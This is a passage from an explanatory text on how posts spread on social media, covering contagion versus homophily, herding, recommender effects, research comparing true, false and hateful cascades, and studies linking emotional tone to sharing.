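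That means homophily can explain much less here than it did in the Yahoo study. The two results are compatible because two friends can easily want the same phone service but seldom find the same web page independently in the same week. Hiding a link removed both the information and the friend's endorsement, so the experiment doesn't show how much the friend's name mattered.

Even when the link was hidden, people who shared it tended to do so soon after their friend. The median delay was 20 hours, compared with 6 hours when they could see the link. They were also more likely to share a hidden link when several friends had shared it. Both patterns appeared among people who had not seen their friends' posts on Facebook, although such patterns are often taken as signs of contagion.

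The same experiment tested Granovetter's idea. Individually, close friends had more influence. Users were 2.83 times as likely to share a visible link from someone who had commented on their posts three times in the past three months as one from someone who had never commented. But users saw far more links from people they hardly interacted with, and those weak ties accounted for most of the total influence. Weak ties also tended to supply links users would not have found elsewhere.

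Bakshy and colleagues conclude that simple contagion drove most of the spread of information on Facebook. This is partly because only 4.2% of the links in the feed came from more than one friend, which left few chances for reinforcement. Seeing a link in the feed raised the chance of sharing it by more percentage points when several friends had shared it than when only one had. Most plausibly, a single source is enough for most everyday links, while reinforcement matters more for acts that are controversial, risky or demanding. A single post can also spread by simple and complex contagion at once. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* describes a method that uses data on each person and their contacts to classify that person's adoption as spontaneous, simple or complex, though its accuracy varied in simulated data.

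### Why hubs matter, and why paying one may not work

Hubs, accounts with very large followings, matter most when one exposure is enough to make someone share. If 0.1% of viewers share a post, a celebrity with 100,000 viewers averages 100 direct shares, while an ordinary account with 100 viewers averages 0.1. As with Ana's post, a larger first audience makes the cascade bigger without raising R.

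A company that pays a celebrity to post therefore buys one large broadcast. Whether the post travels further depends on whether the followers want to share it and on who follows them. If people need to see it from several sources before sharing it, the celebrity counts as only one. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) likewise links hubs to simple contagion and clusters to complex contagion in its review of earlier research.

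Simulations support this emphasis on the audience. Watts and Dodds argued in 2007 that large cascades depend mainly on a critical mass of easily influenced people, and Ormerod and Evans (2011) report supporting results in *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*. *Beyond network centrality* reports that, in real social media data, estimates of users' influence and susceptibility to influence predicted future "superspreaders" better than network position alone did.

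Looking only at posts that spread widely exaggerates the influence of accounts with large followings, because it leaves out their posts that didn't spread. A fair test would count all of those accounts' posts.

### How a crowd can settle on the wrong choice

People also use other people's choices as evidence. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of herding that show why even sensible people might copy others.

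In this example, Ana's neighbours decide one after another whether her warning is true, and each announces the decision. Each neighbour has a private signal, such as the taste of their own water, that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

The first neighbour has only their own signal and follows it. If the second gets the opposite signal, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second neighbour also follows their own signal and the choices are split one to one. If the second agrees with the first, one choice leads by two. A third neighbour with the opposite signal then has one piece of evidence against two, and does better by copying. The third neighbour would make the same choice with either signal, so later neighbours learn nothing from it, and the fourth and everyone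 after are in the same position.

Each pair of neighbours therefore has three possible results:

| Signals of the two neighbours | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone copies the right choice |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone copies the wrong choice |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | The next pair starts again from a tie |

Since a tie only restarts the process, the chance that the crowd ends up wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. If undecided people toss a coin, that chance rises to about 25%. Under the original rule, copying begins after 3.4 people on average, and adding thousands more doesn't improve the result. If 101 neighbours instead voted at once on their own signals, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

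Herds of this kind are fragile. A thousand neighbours may agree because of a lead of only two signals. If a public test as reliable as one neighbour's signal contradicted them, the lead would fall to one, and people would start using their own evidence again.

Likes and view counts resemble the announcements because they show earlier choices without the reasons for them. A viewer may take 5,000 likes as 5,000 separate judgements when most of those people were copying. But platforms differ from the model. The neighbours see everyone who rejects the warning, while a like count leaves out people who scrolled past, and a view count includes people who thought the post was nonsense. Users often share to amuse friends or support their side, so there may be no right answer for them to find. The model also assumes that everyone faces the choice, whereas on a platform the count can affect who sees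 the post.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how much chance matters when people can see one another's choices. In their 2006 Music Lab experiment, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw no information about what others had done. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each of the eight worlds.

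Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the worlds with download counts, because different songs became popular in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. The best songs, judged by how often visitors who couldn't see the counts chose them, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th on this measure of quality finished first in one world and 40th in another.

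In the worlds with sorted lists, a leading song had both a higher count and a better place on the page. A simulation by Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, isolates the effect of placement. Its 1,000 artificial users picked posts at random from a 12-post feed and reacted to them or commented on them, so no post was better than another and nobody copied anyone. When the feed ranked all recent posts by popularity, only 1.8% of posts ever appeared in it, compared with 38.5% when it showed the newest first. A post's popularity after two hours correlated almost perfectly with its later exposure (0.98), so the ranking rule was enough to make an accidental lead last.

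### When the feed ignores who follows whom

Morini and colleagues also tested how much the follower network matters once a recommender is choosing posts. In one version, up to 60% of each feed came from followed accounts, and posts were still ranked by popularity. Far more posts (74.3%) got some exposure, and early popularity predicted later exposure less closely. But the best-connected 5% of accounts reached a share of users up to 40 percentage points higher than when the same feed was in chronological order. Ranking every post on the platform by popularity gave these accounts no such advantage. In larger simulated networks of up to 10,000 users, drawing on followed accounts no longer softened the effects of popularity.

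TikTok's feed is the main real-world example of one that largely bypasses the follower network. According to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), it starts from signals such as how long a new user watches a video. Baumann and colleagues found that their bots' feeds usually shifted strongly towards each bot's assigned interests within the first 200 videos.

This weakens the advantage of having many followers but doesn't solve the problem of homophily. A recommender that shows a video to people with similar viewing habits brings together an audience who would have liked it anyway, even though none of them know each other. If many of them then share it, the result can look like contagion. Matching users on their friends or location won't remove the similarity, because the recommender selected them by their behaviour, which outsiders usually can't see.

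### How far success can be predicted

A post's success is much easier to predict once it has begun to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and Dow (2014) studied reshared photos on Facebook and predicted well whether a cascade would keep growing. Their predictions of relative growth improved as they observed more reshares. Early on, many direct reshares were a better sign of a large cascade than a long chain. Separate cascades of the same photo differed greatly in size, so the photo alone didn't determine its success, but the researchers could still predict which cascade would become the largest.

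Success is harder to predict before anyone has reacted. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguish two reasons why predictions fail. Researchers may lack data or good models, or the outcome may depend on chance events that no data could reveal in advance. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in the size of Twitter cascades. When they simulated spread on a network similar to Twitter, where they controlled all the inputs, the realistic limits on accuracy were not far from what they had achieved with real data. Better data would probably help somewhat, but much of the uncertainty would remain.

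### What one hit can tell you

Success is some evidence that a post was unusually appealing, but it can be weak evidence even when appeal matters a lot. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million posts are exceptionally appealing. Each of those has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, while each of the others has a 0.01% chance. The appealing posts produce 10 hits and the ordinary ones about 100. A hit is about 90 times as likely as a random post to be exceptional, yet ten out of eleven hits are ordinary posts that got lucky. The same thing happens whenever ordinary posts vastly outnumber exceptional ones.

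An explanation of why a single post took off is hard to test. Someone can always point to its emotional wording, the celebrity who shared it or the close-knit group where it started, but thousands of forgotten posts had the same features. Comparing several posts is more informative. If the same claim does well when unconnected people post it, its content probably helps. If everything from one account does well, the account's audience is a more likely explanation.

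Many of the people who shared Ana's warning drink the same water. Nobody could tell from her post alone whether the wording, the network or the shared water supply mattered most. If three other residents had posted the same warning that morning and got almost no shares, the wording would be a poor explanation for her post's reach, and her followers or early luck would be a better one.

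## Comparing false and hateful posts with other posts

Comparing Ana's warning with three similar ones can help explain why hers spread widely, but it can't show whether false posts in general spread differently from true ones. To test that, researchers need thousands of posts of each kind, each reliably labeled as true or false. They also need to check that the false posts don't differ from the true ones in some other way that affects their spread, such as who posted them.

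### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) made the best-known comparison in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, and searched tweets from 2006 to 2017 for replies that linked to those verdicts. They counted each post that had received such a reply, together with its retweets, as one cascade. They found about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times. The paper's abstract calls these cascades "stories", but one story can have many cascades, because each person who posts it independently starts a new one.

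False stories exceeded true ones in size, depth, breadth, structural virality and speed. True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. No true cascade went deeper than 10 steps, but the deepest false ones passed 19. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to get to 1,500 people and 20 times as long to get to a depth of 10. Political stories were the largest group, with about 45,000 cascades, and false political stories spread further and faster than other false ones. The people counted here are users who took part in a cascade. The study had no data on views, so it didn't measure reach.

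Research on other platforms and in other countries found similar patterns. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news had higher structural virality than true news on the Chinese platform Weibo. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that true content in Chilean Twitter data took 6 hours to reach the size that false content reached in 2 hours. The Chilean sample was small, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

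The most dramatic of these numbers describe rare, very large cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For size, this is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of false and true cascades above that threshold. In a second sample of 13,240 cascades, the distance was 0.131 for size and 0.066 for structural virality. The shares therefore differ by at most about 13 percentage points for size and 7 for structural virality, and most false cascades look much like most true ones on both measures.

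Differences between the accounts don't explain why false stories spread further. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently. After adjusting for such features of the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. They also ran the analysis with and without the accounts that a bot-detection program flagged. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, and false stories spread further in both analyses.

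The researchers suggested novelty as a reason. They took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours, sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users could have seen in the 60 days before retweeting, and sorted the tweets into 200 topics. False rumours differed more from these earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false stories also contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true stories contained more words associated with sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Apart from surprise, the differences in emotion were small.

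Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. Their novelty test included only people who had shared a rumour, and a stronger test would also include people who saw one and scrolled past. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false* found that false rumours with more positive language had larger cascades, as did true rumours with more negative language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that false stories spread because they upset people.

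Comparing cascades can also give a different result from comparing stories. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. If 5,000 people independently post a true story and each gets two retweets, 15,000 posts carry the story, but each cascade contains only three. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumours in which the true ones had more shares per rumour. They consider it less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became common.

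### Matching cascades by size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader and to have higher structural virality. If false cascades are larger, they will usually score higher on these measures even if true and false stories spread in the same way. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalyzed the same Twitter data to see how much of the difference cascade size explained.

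They paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false cascade of the same size and dropped every unmatched cascade. They then compared the shapes of the rest. In the invented example below, true and false cascades of the same size have the same average depth.

| Size of cascade | Average depth | True cascades | False cascades | False cascades kept after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 posts | 2 | 470 | 1,600 | 470 |
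| 100 posts | 4 | 25 | 300 | 25 |
| 1,000 posts | 8 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |

Before matching, the average depth is 2.60 for false cascades and 2.16 for true ones, so false stories seem to travel through longer chains. After matching, both averages are 2.16. But false cascades are more often large, with 20% of all false cascades having at least 100 posts, compared with 6% of all true ones.

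In the real data, too, the differences in shape almost disappeared once Juul and Ugander controlled for size. The remaining difference was that false stories were more likely to grow large. The researchers describe these stories as more infectious, meaning that they had a higher reproduction number, R.

Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why a difference in R alone would produce this result. In a standard model of contagion, a cascade of four accounts needs exactly three new shares and four moments at which an account stops passing the post on. Suppose that each of these seven events is a new share with probability p. Any particular tree of four accounts then has this probability:

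p³ × (1 − p)⁴ × (a number that depends on the tree's shape but not on p)

Raising p changes the likelihood of every four-account tree by the same factor, so the ratio of chains to stars of that size stays the same. Large cascades of all shapes become more common, and a moderate difference in how readily people share can greatly change how common the largest ones are. In this model, raising R by 70%, from 0.5 to 0.85, increases the mean cascade size from 2 posts to 6.7, and the share of cascades with at least 100 posts rises from practically zero to about 1%.

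Juul and Ugander also applied their method to the Twitter videos, pictures, news and petitions that Goel and colleagues had studied. Here the structural differences persisted after they matched cascades by size. Petitions still had deeper and more viral cascades than other content did at the same cascade size, so petitions probably spread in a different way, not just more or less easily.

Spotting false stories by the shape of their cascades is therefore difficult. Ugander told Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that limiting the role of hubs or flagging stories that arrive through long chains would slow true and false news alike. Matching cascades by size left out the biggest false ones, because no true cascade was of similar size, and the omitted cascades may matter most to the public. The trees also depend on guesses about where each share came from.

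### More infectious, or shown to more willing people?

A higher R can mean that more people see each share or that more of those who see it pass it on. The false stories might be more appealing, or they might circulate among people who share a lot. Twitter's ranked feed, introduced in 2016, might also have shown them to more people. Vosoughi and colleagues couldn't separate these possibilities because they didn't know who had seen each story.

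Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and estimated what each person could have seen from a sample of tweets by the accounts they followed. They then calculated how often people shared a political link after potential exposure to it. When the source suited a person's politics, this sharing rate did not differ significantly between fake news sources and others. The researchers concluded that fake news may not be more viral than real news.

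This weakens the inference that people generally prefer falsehood. A false political story may get many retweets because it mostly appears in the feeds of people who already agree with it. The result doesn't directly contradict the 70% figure, because Grinberg and colleagues judged whole websites, looked only at politics and left the most active accounts out of this part of the analysis, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues judged individual claims on many topics.

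A more recent comparison, *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), examined cascades of images on Reddit, using software to label posts as misinformation or AI-generated. Cascades with both labels had an average of 27 posts and a structural virality of 7.14, compared with 2.3 posts and 0.19 for cascades with neither. The study also reports that the number of labelled posts in a cascade was the best predictor of its virality. These results are also hard to interpret, because a cascade with more posts has more chances to contain a labelled one, so large cascades may have the labels simply because they are large.

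The study's measures of shape add little. In all four groups, average depth is exactly one less than average size, which can happen only if each repost descends from the one before it. Every cascade is therefore a single chain, and a longer chain automatically has higher structural virality. Real reposts seldom form only single chains, so the pattern probably comes from the way the researchers linked the posts.

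*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) tested whether software could tell true from false discussion threads about news events it had not seen in training. Given a random true thread and a random false one, it would correctly identify the false one 54% to 56% of the time, depending on the information it used, compared with 50% for guessing. The test covered only six events, and only threads with at least 15 replies, but it gives little reason to think that the public response to a post shows whether it is true.

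### How posts come to be labelled false

Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already getting attention. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 false posts reach a large audience. If fact-checkers examine half of those and only 1% of the rest, they check 50 widely seen posts and 99 obscure ones. About a third of the posts they checked would then have had a large audience, compared with 1% of all false posts. Anyone who treated the checked posts as a random sample would greatly overestimate how often false posts reach a large audience.

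The problem matters more because fact-checkers don't choose true posts in the same way as false ones. They have little reason to check an accurate report that nobody doubts. On Facebook in 2020, they had rated about 114,000 widely shared posts false and only about 2,000 true, according to González-Bailón and colleagues. Meta used signals that probably rose with reach to pick out posts for them to consider.

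The Twitter data were filtered further, because they included a post only if somebody had replied with a link to a fact-check. Ana's warning would almost certainly be missing, and so would most ordinary true news. The study therefore compared false claims with true claims that somebody had doubted enough to look up, which may differ from other true posts.

Vosoughi and colleagues built their second sample to test for this bias. Three students checked rumours that no fact-checking organisation had investigated and agreed on 90% of the cascades. The results were nearly identical to the main ones, so fact-checkers' choices alone probably did not create the gap. However, a rumour-detection algorithm had found these posts, so the sample still left out true news that never became a rumour.

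Dividing stories into true and false also hides those that are partly true. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, counted how often 123 stories resurfaced in about 2 million tweets. A story's ambiguity predicted its resurfacing better than its falsity did. Only nine of the stories had mixed ratings, and the models explained little of the variation, so the result is a reason to analyze such stories separately but not a firm estimate of how often they resurface.

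Labelling websites instead of posts misses false claims in reputable newspapers and in posts without a link. The Facebook study gives a rough estimate of how many are missed. Of the 114,000 posts that fact-checkers had rated false, only about 16,000 (14%) also counted as coming from an untrustworthy source. That category covered Pages, Groups and websites with at least two false ratings, but users had posted 89% of the false material, usually without a link. A study that relied on a list of untrustworthy sources would have mainly examined publishers.

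### Misinformation on Facebook in 2020

Among Facebook posts with at least 100 reshares during the 2020 US election, those rated false were reshared and viewed less than posts overall. They averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts. About 10.6% of false posts from Pages reached 100,000 views, less than half the rate for Page posts generally, and only 2.7% of false posts from users did.

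Part of the reason is that users, who have smaller audiences than Pages, started most of the false cascades. When González-Bailón and colleagues adjusted for who started a cascade, its topic and the kinds of people taking part, misinformation was associated with larger cascades than other content. False posts thus seem less successful than posts overall, but more successful than similar posts.

The researchers also compared cascades of the same size, following Juul and Ugander, but here the differences remained. False posts had deeper cascades with higher structural virality than other posts with the same number of reshares. They also gained fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues had found on Twitter.

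Moderation is one plausible explanation for the long, slow chains. In 2020, Meta reduced the visibility of Pages that had received two false ratings within 90 days and of Groups that had received three. Users did not face the same penalties, so they could keep passing false posts from friend to friend while Pages and Groups had a reason to avoid them. This difference would produce such chains even if nothing about false claims made them spread that way. Meta extended the policy to users in 2021, and González-Bailón and colleagues suggest checking whether long chains then became less common. They couldn't check this themselves because their data ended in February 2021.

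The comparison group was also different. False stories on Twitter were compared with fact-checked true ones, while those on Facebook were compared with everything else that people reshared, including celebrity news and recipes from Pages with huge followings. Even without moderation, false political posts might have relied more on chains of reshares than that mixture did.

Meta tightened its rules further around the election with emergency measures known as "break the glass", including one meant to interrupt the viral spread of misinformation. The researchers pieced together a timeline from public sources and treated 9 October to 10 December 2020, and January 2021, as periods of strict moderation. Between July and December, the number of new large cascades fell by about 30% overall, about 70% for political posts and about 90% for misinformation. Daily views of widely shared misinformation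 dropped from about 50 million in July to almost none just before election day.

Views jumped the day after the vote, then fell again during November. The number of large misinformation cascades rose about tenfold in December, as Meta withdrew the emergency measures. Interest in politics normally grows before an election, so the fall before the vote is difficult to explain without moderation. The December rise also fits that explanation.

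The study was not an experiment, and it can't show how much the emergency measures achieved by themselves. The decline began in July, months before the measures started, and there was no comparison group without them. Several measures also ran at once, and Meta did not give the academic researchers the further details they requested. González-Bailón and colleagues think, reasonably given the timing, that moderation in general became stricter as the election approached and that the emergency measures sped this up.

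### A few people do most of the sharing

Grinberg and colleagues found that 0.1% of the accounts in their 2016 Twitter panel made about 80% of all shares from fake news sources. In a panel of 16,442, that is only about 16 accounts, too few to say much about what kind of people they were. Potential exposure was also concentrated, with 1% of the panel receiving 80% of it. Outside the most active accounts, the average person had about 204 links to fake news sources available in the last month of the campaign. If people saw 5% of the tweets available to them, the average person saw about ten of these links.

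Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated this analysis for the 2020 election with a panel of 664,391 registered voters. They defined supersharers as the most prolific sharers who together made 80% of the tweets linking to fake news sources. This group contained only 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel. Sharing of political news from other sources was also concentrated, but less so, with 11,199 people, or 1.7% of the panel, accounting for 80% of it.

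Supersharers were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the panel as a whole, and 59% were women. They were also more likely than others to be registered Republicans. At most about 7% of supersharers in 2020 appeared to be bots, although Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers in 2016 used some automation. Supersharers posted at much the same times of day as other people, and three quarters of their tweets were retweets, which they most likely made by hand throughout the day.

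Supersharers supplied much less than 80% of the fake news that people could see. About 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer. For those followers, supersharers supplied on average 24.4% of the fake news available from followed accounts, and 11.3% of the followers had no other source of it. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues explain in the supplement that these estimates leave out recommended posts and ignore the order of the feed, so they may differ from what appeared on people's screens.

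González-Bailón and colleagues estimated from a panel of volunteers that about 1% of Facebook users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. Larger misinformation cascades involved users who were, on average, older and more conservative. These findings resemble those from Twitter, even though the Facebook study labelled individual posts rather than websites.

Averages can also mislead when a few accounts do most of the sharing. If a handful of accounts share a false story hundreds of times, the story can look popular even though most people who see it ignore it. The number of different people who shared it, and the fraction of its viewers they represent, are better measures of its appeal.

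### Hateful posts

Researchers have studied cascades of hateful posts much less than cascades of false ones. *The Virality of Hate Speech on Social Media* (2022) compared hateful and normal posts on Twitter and found large differences on three measures.

| Average per cascade | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 22.10 | 2.73 |
| Lifetime | 310 hours | 48 hours |
| Structural virality | 0.52 | 0.23 |

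The direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The paper gives an average of 2.51 retweets for all cascades, which is lower than the average for either group and can't be right if every cascade belongs to one of them. The distribution is also heavily skewed, so a few enormous cascades can greatly raise an average. These raw averages also don't adjust for how many followers the posters had.

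The numbers also don't show that hate travels through longer chains. A tree of just two accounts has a structural virality of 1, so averages of 0.52 and 0.23 are possible only if most posts got no retweets and the researchers scored them as zero. The average for hateful posts could be higher simply because more of them got at least one retweet. To find out whether hate spreads differently once people start sharing it, researchers would need to compare hateful and normal cascades of the same size, started by authors with similar followings.

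## Testing whether emotional tone makes people share

Hateful posts may get more retweets because hostility moves people to share them, because of who posts them, or because the feed shows them to more people. The same uncertainty applies to frightening, furious and heartwarming posts. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers need a way to measure it and a comparison between posts that differ in tone but little else.

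### Different kinds of emotion

Tone has several parts, which studies don't always separate. Valence is how positive or negative a post is. Arousal is how worked up its emotion tends to make people: anger, anxiety and awe are arousing, while sadness and contentment are calmer. Moral outrage is anger at someone who seems to have done wrong, whereas out-group hostility is aimed at a rival group. Ana could have written about her town's water in any of these ways:

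| Post | Valence | Arousal | Moral outrage | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our water just won a national prize!" | Positive | High | No | No |
| "I miss the old spring. It's gone for good." | Negative | Low | No | No |
| "Don't drink the tap water! It's contaminated!" | Negative | High | No | No |
| "The manager knew for weeks and hid it. Shameful!" | Negative | High | Yes | No |
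| "The other party's voters will drink anything." | Negative | Low | No | Yes |

A score for negativity alone does not distinguish between the last four posts. Outrage and out-group hostility often occur together, but people also get outraged at their own side, and they can sneer at the other side without anger.

### Four ways to measure tone

The simplest way to measure a post's emotional tone is to count words from a list. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* used a more refined tool, VADER, for English tweets. VADER gives each word an emotional intensity, applies some grammar rules and produces a score from −1 (extremely negative) to +1 (extremely positive). Word lists are quick to apply and easy to check, but they don't account for context. For example, "Chlorine will kill the bacteria" is good news about tap water, but "kill" appears on lists of moral and emotional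 words.

A word list that works on one topic can fail on another. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) tested how well a model based on word lists could distinguish tweets that people had judged to be moral from other tweets. Given one of each, the model would pick the moral one 83% of the time for tweets about #MeToo, but only 52% of the time for a collection containing hate speech, compared with 50% for guessing.

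Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. One such classifier, Detoxify, predicts what fraction of human raters would call a comment toxic. It gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63, although the sentence has no rude words. Its developers warn that harmless swearing can push scores too high. Classifiers also tend to do worse on kinds of text that were missing from their training data. *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this problem in detectors of moral language.

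Large language models can take more context into account, but they aren't always more accurate. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rallo Vanderchmitt and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with human labels. In deciding whether a tweet was moral, a specialised classifier was right 76% of the time, the small language model GPT-4.1-nano 72%, and two word lists 68% and 70%. In identifying which moral value a tweet expressed, one of the word lists did best at 55%, while GPT-4.1-nano was right only 46% of the time.

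Researchers usually check the other three methods against human ratings, but readers misjudge tone too. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged Twitter users said they felt when they posted with how outraged readers judged them to be. Readers tended to see more outrage than the users reported. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to what users feel when they post, though readers' impressions may matter more for whether those readers share the post.

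Random mistakes in labeling tone usually make its effect look smaller. Suppose half of all posts are outraged and get twice as many shares as the calm ones. If software mislabels 30% of each kind, the posts it calls outraged will average 1.7 shares for every 1.3 among those it calls calm, so the doubling looks like a 31% increase. Mistakes that depend on the topic can make an effect appear where there is none. If a word list counts "kill" as emotional in every tweet about a shooting, public interest in the shooting will look like an effect of emotional language.

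### Which tones go with more sharing

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman recorded which of nearly 7,000 New York Times articles reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. Positive articles reached it more often than negative ones, but arousal also mattered. A one-standard-deviation increase in the anger an article evoked went with 34% higher odds of making the list. The same increase in awe went with 30% higher odds and in anxiety with 21% higher odds, while for sadness the odds were 16% lower. The researchers adjusted for how prominently the website had displayed each article.

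Political posts on Twitter show a less consistent pattern. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one list of moral words and one of emotional words, and classed words on both lists, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets on average. Purely moral words made little or no difference, and purely emotional words had a smaller effect, and none for gun control.

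Whether positive or negative words did better depended on the topic:

| Change in retweets per moral-emotional word | All | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +19% | +19% | +9% (borderline) |
| Same-sex marriage | +17% | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | +24% | +31% | No clear effect |

Anger was also associated with more retweets for climate change but fewer for same-sex marriage, where most of the conversation was celebratory. Sadness was the only specific emotion with a consistent effect across topics, reducing retweets by 27% on average, which fits Berger and Milkman's finding. The effect of moral-emotional words on retweets was stronger among people who shared the tweet author's political leaning, by 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change.

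Other studies have also disagreed about negativity. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative tweets spread more than positive ones after both good and bad political news. But in tweets about COVID-19 research, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each additional positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets and that negative words had no clear effect. People may share a scientific paper to recommend it, while they often share political news to object to something.

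Hostility towards the other side is more strongly and consistently associated with sharing than negativity is. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news organisations and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the rival party or its politicians was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. This association was about 4.8 times as strong as that of negative words and 6.7 times as strong as that of moral-emotional words. Words about the other side also predicted Facebook's "angry" reaction. The study counted any mention of the other side, so hostility is inferred from these reactions and from the kinds of accounts that posted. The result may not apply to ordinary users.

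In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, Killian McLoughlin, William Brady and colleagues (2024) studied more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets. They found that links to low-credibility sources drew more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. Outrage was associated with more sharing of both kinds of link, at least as strongly for misinformation. This suggests one reason why some false stories spread widely, but not that falsehood itself helps, since an accurate report of a real scandal can provoke the same anger.

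### What 20% per word implies

Brady and colleagues estimated their 2017 effect with a model that multiplies the expected number of retweets by the same factor for each additional word:

expected retweets = retweets without such words × 1.20^(number of moral-emotional words)

If a tweet would get 10 retweets with no such words, one raises the expected number to 12 and a second raises it to 14.4. The increases compound, so two words imply 44% more retweets. Using the separate estimates for the three topics, the increase for two words ranges from 37% to 54%. These are averages over very unequal outcomes, since at least 70% of the tweets in each dataset got no retweets.

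A 20% rise in retweets can come from a smaller rise in each viewer's willingness to share, because shares lead to further shares. If the post and every share of it each lead to an average of R = 0.5 further shares, the post gets one share in total on average. Raising R to about 0.545 raises that total to 1.2, so a 9% increase in people's willingness to share would produce the whole 20% rise.

The model also doesn't show that adding two words to a tweet would get it more retweets. People choose their words in response to events, which can also affect sharing. After a mass shooting, for example, people write the word "kill" and want to pass on news. Activists use more moral language than most people, and their followers may be unusually eager to share. Brady and colleagues adjusted for follower counts, verified accounts, links and media, but none of these measures how newsworthy an event was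 or how eager an author's followers were to share.

### The letters X, Y and Z

Brady and colleagues found that tweets with more moral-emotional words were retweeted more, a pattern they called "moral contagion". Burton and colleagues reproduced the original results from the same data, then applied the method to six other sets of tweets and found the pattern in only two. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more retweets in the tweets about COVID-19 and 28% more in those about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. When they adjusted for the same features as the original study, the COVID-19 effect disappeared and the Mueller effect was 27%.

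Some of the four failures are weak evidence. The Women's March set had only 3,778 tweets, so its estimate was compatible with anything from 23% fewer retweets to 38% more for each moral-emotional word. The set on the 2016 US election included only tweets with over 1,000 retweets, which left out almost everything that hadn't spread. The #MeToo set is harder to dismiss because it had about 151,000 tweets, and each moral-emotional word went with 9% fewer retweets.

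Burton and colleagues also counted how many times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Nobody has a theory of why these letters should make people share, but tweets with more of them got more retweets in four of the six sets. In the three largest sets, each additional letter went with 8% to 13% more retweets. The letter count predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did by itself in five sets. Length may partly explain this, since longer tweets contain more of every letter. But in each of the three largest sets, the typical effect of the letters remained positive across dozens of combinations of adjustments, some of which included tweet length.

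The researchers got contradictory results for moral-emotional words when they varied which features they adjusted for and whether they dropped the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets. Across these combinations, the median result was about 20% more retweets per moral-emotional word for COVID-19, 11% more for the Mueller investigation and 2% fewer for #MeToo. It is hard to say whether the most shared tweets should be dropped, because very rare, very large successes are a normal part of sharing.

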